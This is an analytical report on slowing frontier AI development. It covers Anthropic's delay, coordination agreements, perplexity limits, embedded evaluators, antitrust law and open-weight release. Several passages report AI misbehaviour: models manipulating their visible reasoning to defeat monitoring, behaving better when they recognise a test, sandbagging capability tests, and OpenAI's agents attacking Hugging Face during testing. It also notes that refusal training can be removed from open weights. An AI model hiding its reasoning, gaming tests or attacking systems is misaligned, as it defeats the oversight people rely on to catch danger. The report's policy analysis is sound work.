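| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if each lost the full 14 days, the total would be only 84 days. The delays wouldn't fully add up, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

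Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 37 days is about a tenth of a year. Anthropic could still lose its lead by waiting that long, since CA23 predicts that the company will have less than a month of lead to use when it most needs to slow down. If rivals did not also wait, one of them could then reach superintelligence first, and the public would gain even less than 37 days.

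All of these estimates come from one group's model of a fast takeoff driven by AI research. If progress depends more on very large training runs than the model assumes, the six-week delay will matter more. The staff transfer could be more useful than the delay. A hundred people working for six weeks do more than eleven person-years of work, and they can do it on existing models.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

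On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of a "reckless attempt to amass power". By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, several campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

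*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center's three main charges: that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The charge about pausing is accurate, although the signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is hard to reconcile with a public announcement and an interview in *Time*. The charge about self-improvement describes a tension that Amodei concedes, since Anthropic is helping to speed up the process it warns about.

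Amodei had answered similar criticisms in his October reply to Calvin. He argued that Anthropic's costly safety decisions far outweighed the actions on Calvin's list. His examples included delaying the release of Mythos, supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He described Anthropic's large computing deals and its spending on automated research as ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and he accepted that the company had made some mistakes. Mowshowitz agrees that the safety decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. In the essay announcing the training delay, twelve days after the statement, Amodei stood by the strategy and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

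The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that Anthropic can be the most careful of the leading developers and still not be careful enough. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and say they singled it out because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Such criticism could push Anthropic to live up to its reputation, but it could also lead other developers to promise less, because a company that never promised to pause can't be accused of breaking that promise.

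## Agreements between companies

When OpenAI paused training, it could not tell whether its rivals were holding back too, and Anthropic's delay left other companies free to catch up. Both problems would shrink if the leading developers slowed down together and let outsiders check that they had, which is the aim of Amodei's three-step plan. Embedded evaluators would let each company trust what the others say about their work. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed. Their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

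Amodei writes that the steps need not come in this order and that some may be much harder than others. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn from them how advanced AI goes wrong. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so extra time is now more useful. But Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Amodei called for slower progress without explaining how anyone would measure the pace.

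### What an agreement needs

An agreement to go slower needs a quantity to limit, a way to measure it, a way to detect cheating in time to respond, and a consequence for cheating. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), an early proposal, relies on safety tests. If they show that a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses related work and notifies the other developers, who also pause until adequate precautions are in place. In the weakest version, only public pressure holds companies to the agreement, while in stronger versions they sign a contract, share a single auditor or face a legal requirement.

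Detection matters because an agreement does not remove the reward for being first. Gan points out that if all labs slow equally, none loses its place, so a lab that secretly speeds up still improves its odds. In Gan's baseline, three equal labs each have a 33 percent chance of winning the commercial prize. A secret lead of three months would raise one lab's chance to about 38 percent, and a lead of a year to about 55 percent.

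Suppose a lab that cheats is caught by the other labs half the time. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed twice what the lab gains by it. That gain is about a tenth of the prize for a three-month lead and 44 percent of it for a year's lead. This calculation leaves out the extra danger that the lab creates for itself by cheating. A modest penalty may be enough if evaluators can spot cheating within weeks, but if they take a year, few penalties that companies could impose on each other would be large enough.

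### Choosing what to limit

| Quantity | How to measure it | How a company could get round a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Count chips, running time and electricity | Use more efficient methods, or do more of the work after the main training run |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Inspect records of what the chips are running | Label research as customer service, or buy more chips |
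| Capability scores | Run the same tests on every model | Have the model do badly on the tests, or keep the best model away from them |
| Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Test every model on text that none has seen | Improve the model in ways that perplexity does not register |
| Waiting period before using a new model in research | Compare the date training ended with records of use | Make many small updates, none of which counts as a new model |

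Computing power is the easiest of these to check from outside, because large data centres are hard to hide. But a fixed limit gets looser every year as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company keeping to a limit set today could in two years train a model that would now need eight times as much computing power. AI systems that help with research could shorten the halving time further.

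A limit on research share would be closest to the common rule in Gan's model, but it would have to be strict. Labs keep adding chips, so a slower lab reaches each stage with more of them. In the model, cutting the share from 50 to 25 percent therefore lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 to 22 months. The modeled probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 52 percent if every lab kept its share to 10 percent, and to 40 percent if every lab kept to 5 percent. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts seem very unlikely to accept either limit voluntarily.

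Capability scores come closest to measuring what people are worried about, but they depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. A company bound by a limit would also want a low score, whereas developers now compete to publish high ones. A waiting period would be easier to police for evaluators who can see the company's internal records, but it would achieve less because researchers could keep using the previous model while they wait.

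### OpenAI's proposal

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed two principles for all frontier developers. It wants "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and it wants developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

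That threshold may not be far away. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company was becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning. The models are getting better at manipulating their reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Pachocki concluded that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards.

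OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in pretraining it learns to predict the next one. Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a test passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, the probability of the whole passage. Because there are three tokens, the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI uses the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

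Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. The scores below come from a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them into the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

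| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Perplexity's main advantage over counting chips is that it reflects improvements in efficiency. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, the model's score stays the same, but a limit on computing power would now allow a much more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that two METR employees welcomed the publication for reasons like this.

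But perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, because almost all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 30 for each. If one model splits the passage into 30 tokens and the other into 40, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75. That difference of 0.25 is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but differences in training data would remain. Cornelißen reports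 that OpenAI also tested its models on its own internal source code, so rivals would need a different test that nobody had trained on.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty, raised by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Any limit would therefore rest on a guess about which abilities lie just beyond it. A sensible agreement would probably combine perplexity with direct tests of dangerous abilities. Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers such tests but has not named a specific measure.

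OpenAI's proposal includes a quantity to limit and a way to measure it. Constantin points out that it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes about technology and education, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description understates the value of the published scores. Publishing them has a downside for OpenAI and gives other companies a reason to publish theirs.

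### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could do the checking that OpenAI's proposal leaves unspecified. In Amodei's plan, they verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models are aligned. They examine the training process as well as finished models, because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

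In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team of evaluators from METR, which would publish its findings, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators must not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

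The first results, published on 5 November, were mixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk of AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was therefore willing to disagree publicly with the company whose offices it was using.

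METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which anyone enforcing a pacing agreement would want to know. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material.

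This is a bigger obstacle to public scrutiny than to an agreement between companies. OpenAI would only need to know whether Anthropic had stayed within the limit, and an evaluator could report that without revealing Anthropic's training methods or other secrets. OpenAI would have to trust the evaluator, though, which would probably be easier if the same organisation worked inside both companies.

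Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. US regulators station examiners inside the largest banks and can demand documents, order changes and impose fines. METR has none of these powers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

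Money is less of a constraint than it was. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it should be able to pay its staff without relying on fees from Anthropic. The commitments don't resolve Karpf's worry that the people who fund evaluators may also have invested in the companies.

Even supervisors with legal powers don't always act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not acted forcefully enough. AI evaluators have the added difficulty that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Six people can't inspect everything a large developer does, and a company determined to cheat could run experiments on rented chips that its evaluators never see. Evaluators are more likely to catch carelessness, or a gradual drift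 away from a commitment, than deliberate concealment by senior staff.

### The White House Accord

Six companies accepted outside evaluation in principle on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese or European developer signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

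1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

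The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it contains no legal duties, penalties or limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports.

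Since the accord was signed, Anthropic has mentioned it in announcing METR's access, and Altman has said that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's aim of setting standards. But Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before signing. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so outsiders have no reliable way to tell whether all six have put the four layers in place.

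Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Better audits could make labs safer at a given speed, but the labs would give up some of that safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their current speed. But the labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent.

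The model doesn't measure how well audits work, so it can't show how often an auditor would stop a dangerous AI system. It also has each lab choose one research share for the whole period, so labs can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can respond, and pacing is easier to sustain when they see a rival's progress quickly. The accord's auditors could help sustain pacing if they reported on how fast companies were moving, but under the current text they report only on safety controls.

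### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release and protect their weights. More companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may do more than it discloses, especially on security, so these grades are a lower limit on how far companies kept their commitments. But they show that outsiders could not confirm much of what companies had promised.

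At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. The leading US developers published frameworks, but several other signatories missed the deadline. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety report. Anthropic welcomed the companies' promises in a statement on the Paris summit, but said that governments needed to enforce transparency about their safety plans.

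Companies have done better at sharing safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members have signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and they publish joint reports on how to test and safeguard models. Each company gives up little by sharing this information and all of them benefit, so they have not needed penalties to make it work. A limit on the speed of AI development would be different, because each company would gain by breaking it.

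These promises worked best when they required a document whose absence the public would notice. The accord's requirement for an outside evaluator could work similarly if companies had to name their evaluator and let it publish its findings. The accord's other three layers are inside the company, where the 2023 commitments were hardest to confirm.

### Competition law

An agreement between the leading developers to limit the pace of AI development might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to delay better models resembles a limit on output, but a court might apply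 the rule of reason because the arrangement is unfamiliar and has a safety purpose.

Safety concerns may not be enough to justify an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a slowdown by describing the dangers of racing would be making a similar argument. They would have a better chance if they could show that the agreement improved competition, perhaps by giving customers reliable information about safety.

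European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission could treat both that agreement and one between AI developers as limits on technical development, even though the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public and AI developers would be holding back one that might endanger it.

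Article 101 does allow an agreement that contributes to technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. An agreement that helped avoid a catastrophe would benefit consumers along with everyone else, but the companies would have to show that the danger was real and that no milder measure would be enough. That is difficult when experts disagree so widely about the risk.

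On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a US court on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google endorsed Amodei's essay. They argue that slower progress reduces the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

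The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government to regulate. They may struggle to prove that an agreement existed. US courts generally require more than evidence that competitors behaved alike, and a company can say publicly that slower progress would be good without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would have a much easier case if the companies had signed an agreement to limit the pace of development.

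Much useful cooperation carries little legal risk. Companies can share information about vulnerabilities, do joint safety research, write voluntary technical standards and hire the same evaluator, as long as they don't use these activities to coordinate prices or releases. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and standards work. Companies that notify the government in advance can also reduce the damages they might face. Gan, citing the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the regular meetings the accord calls for may still raise antitrust concerns.

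Companies can ask the US Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the subscribers'. For that, companies would need protection under a statute. In 2020, for example, the government used the Defense Production Act to shield companies that coordinated supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

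Lawyers disagree about whether safety agreements need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law already separates genuine, narrowly drawn safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether such cooperation needs special protection. The answer probably depends on the agreement. Existing law seems adequate for shared evaluators and incident reports, while legal uncertainty alone could deter companies from agreeing to a common limit on speed, since successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. But companies could use a broad exemption to protect their profits or shut out newcomers. Congress could reduce that danger by exempting only limits on research and training, not agreements on prices, and by requiring a government agency to approve each agreement.

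### Whether companies should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks bank supervision works because the law requires banks to admit supervisors and the government can punish banks severely. Without such powers, he expects AI evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would prefer regulators to enforce existing laws and hold AI companies liable for harm.

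Amodei's plan calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, so that the public need not rely on Anthropic's goodwill alone. He had already said in June that government should block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Pachocki similarly wants to turn companies' safety frameworks into widely mandated standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone what Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. That may be true, but a rule that helps Anthropic can still be worth having.

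The better defence of voluntary measures is that companies can adopt them now and they can show lawmakers what works. For example, METR's first reports revealed how much Anthropic would redact, and a law could let someone other than the company make that decision. Karpf's objection is strongest against a private speed limit, because the companies would decide how much risk everyone else should bear and would have a financial interest in setting the limit where it suited them. The subscribers' lead lawyer makes much the same complaint about "private self-serving agreements".

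The US government has made the coordination problem harder to resolve by telling AI companies to police themselves while refusing them permission to slow down together. Companies can still let in outside evaluators, publish their perplexity scores and share warnings without anyone's approval. But a shared limit on the pace of AI development needs legal protection and a penalty that a company cannot escape by withdrawing from the agreement, and only governments can provide those.

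## Open and closed release of models

A limit agreed between the leading companies would bind only those that accepted it. Several other developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can run and improve the model without asking its maker. How developers release their models therefore affects how much control anyone has over them afterwards, and how long the leading companies could slow down before somebody else caught up.

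### From internal use to full publication

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) treats release as a range of options instead of a choice between open and closed. These are the main ones:

| Release | Who can monitor use | Who can repair faults | Who can withdraw the model | Who can study it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | The developer | Staff, and any evaluators the developer lets in |
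| Access through the developer's own service, often paid | The developer | The developer, for every user at once | The developer | Outsiders can test its answers but can't look inside |
| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody | Anyone can examine and alter the model |
| Weights, training data and code | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy, or anyone who can afford to retrain it | Nobody | Anyone can also trace how training shaped it |

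Keeping a model inside the company gives the developer the most control, but the model can still cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, when outsiders knew very little about them.

Most developers of downloadable models publish much less than the term "open source" implies, though people often use it for these models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further, publishing the weights, data and training code of a national model. Some developers also attach conditions to the use of their models. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, which it published in October 2026, lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

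### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model's weights are files of numbers. Copying them costs almost nothing, and each copy works without contact with the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Copies stayed in circulation even after Meta asked websites to remove them. By contrast, when OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, the change reached every user within days.

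Publishing weights also removes most of a developer's safeguards. A closed service usually has filters that check requests and answers, staff who look for suspicious accounts, and a way to ban users. These work only when the model runs on the developer's computers, so a downloaded copy comes without them. The main safeguard left is the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer created that tendency through training, and anyone who has the weights can remove it with more training.

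The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that safeguards barely interfered when it tested recent open models on hacking tasks. AISI also noted that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that learns of a fault can publish a better version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

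### What open models offer

Open release most obviously benefits researchers, who can examine how a model produces its answers instead of studying only the answers, as they usually must with a closed model. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. It also points out that providers can't change or retire a model that users have downloaded, which helps researchers repeat experiments.

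Open models are also cheap. AISI ran several models through a simulated attack on a company network. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price, while the DeepSeek model did worse than a weaker Claude model. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. Competition from open models probably contributed to this fall, along with cheaper chips and better methods.

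A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending its records to an AI company. Amazon used this as a selling point when it released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon wanted to offer businesses a US-made model that protects their prompts and data.

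Openness also gives people outside the large companies some power over the technology. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Few commercial developers would have built models for a language with so small a market. But training a leading model is still far too expensive for such groups, so a few companies decide what the most capable open models are like. Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, shows how concentrated this supply is. Eight of the ten models that handled the most text there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

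The last benefit is that defenders can use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The Hugging Face case shows that skilled defenders can use an open model well in an emergency, but most organisations have far fewer skilled staff, so Papadatos's objection seems strong for them.

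### Misuse and marginal risk

The case against open release is that some users will do harm, and that nobody can see them doing it or take the model away. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an example from October 2026. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. Researchers found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could use those fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. If the developer of a closed model noticed a customer doing this, it could close the account.

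A capable open model doesn't necessarily make the world more dangerous, though, because attackers may already have something as good. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this idea to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that most studies of misuse had not properly assessed marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't assess it properly.

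OpenAI did make the comparison before releasing an open model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises results from a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The new model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same. All the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

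gpt-oss-120b added little risk compared with other open models. The 1.2 points understate the risk it added compared with OpenAI's closed model, because filters and monitoring made the closed model's abilities harder for an attacker to use, while anybody can download gpt-oss-120b.

Even a correct comparison can mislead if developers repeat it for every release, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raise the risk of a serious attack by 2 percent, none looks alarming, but together they raise it by about 22 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns about this kind of accumulation.

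Under the risk management framework, the amount of scrutiny an open model gets would depend on how capable it is compared with the best closed models. A model more capable than every closed model would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well behind the best closed models would get a lighter check. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but the standard would loosen as closed models improved. A model able to help with a biological attack could qualify for a lighter check because closed models had become much more capable.

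### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Since users can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, some researchers try to keep it from learning dangerous information at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the data they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. Somebody who wants to misuse such a model has to teach it the missing material, which is harder than undoing refusal training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

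A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user gave it, so filtering protects less when an attacker can connect the model to a source of documents. The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and a much more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering is less promising against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. Removing this knowledge would also make the model worse at programming, which is what many customers want it for.

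Meta relied partly on extra safety training when it released Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports strong safeguards and states that the model met the thresholds of Meta's own framework. The most informative test of an open model measures how dangerous it is after somebody has tried to remove its safeguards. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss-120b, and such a test would be a reasonable minimum for every large open release.

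### Why companies give models away

Training a leading model is expensive, so companies that publish one for free usually expect to benefit another way. Amazon earns money by renting out computers, and if good models are free, customers have more to spend on the computing power that runs them. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with its own Trainium chips. TechCrunch found it unclear how easily companies could run the model elsewhere at first. In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) gives the simpler reason that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Both explanations can be true, since a customer who values that freedom may still find Amazon's cloud the most convenient place to run Ergo.

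Releasing a model for free can also hurt rivals that sell theirs. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that open models will stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, and so turn AI models into a commodity. That would be disastrous for the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would matter much less to Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising.

Openness also helps some companies recruit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that publishing it makes a company more attractive to them. It is hard to tell how much this matters compared with pay.

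Governments care about open models because businesses come to depend on them. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights are especially useful to Chinese developers because a foreign company that would never send its data to a Chinese service may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wants open AI development to remain centred in the United States and expects developers in China to use Meta's model. Kitson describes Mistral's Large 4, a trillion-parameter model released the same month, as a European challenge to Chinese dominance.

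These reasons weaken when a model is good enough to earn a lot by itself. Meta became known in AI for its open Llama models, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only as a closed model. It partly returned to openness that October, as Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, but it still keeps Muse Wonder, its more advanced model, to itself. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. Alibaba has moved in a similar direction. Epoch AI lists a leading Qwen model from July 2025 as open, but Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through a paid service. An open developer that took the lead from the closed ones might therefore stop publishing its best models. That would reduce the danger of misuse, but the race would continue with a different leader.

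### How far behind open models are

In June 2026, Doubleword, a company that sells computing for open models, drew a trend line through the gap between open and closed models on one test and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026). The company didn't take the projection very seriously, and pointed out that a single test doesn't give a complete picture of what models can do.

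*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a closed model on public sale first matched it. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from the United States, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag changes constantly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model had appeared by 3 December.

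Other estimates vary with the date and the ability measured. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent figure for hacking.

| Measured by | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
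| AISI | Cyber | Models from spring and summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The general lag has changed little in a year, and the two cyber estimates for 2026 overlap. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2, probably the best open model at the time, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

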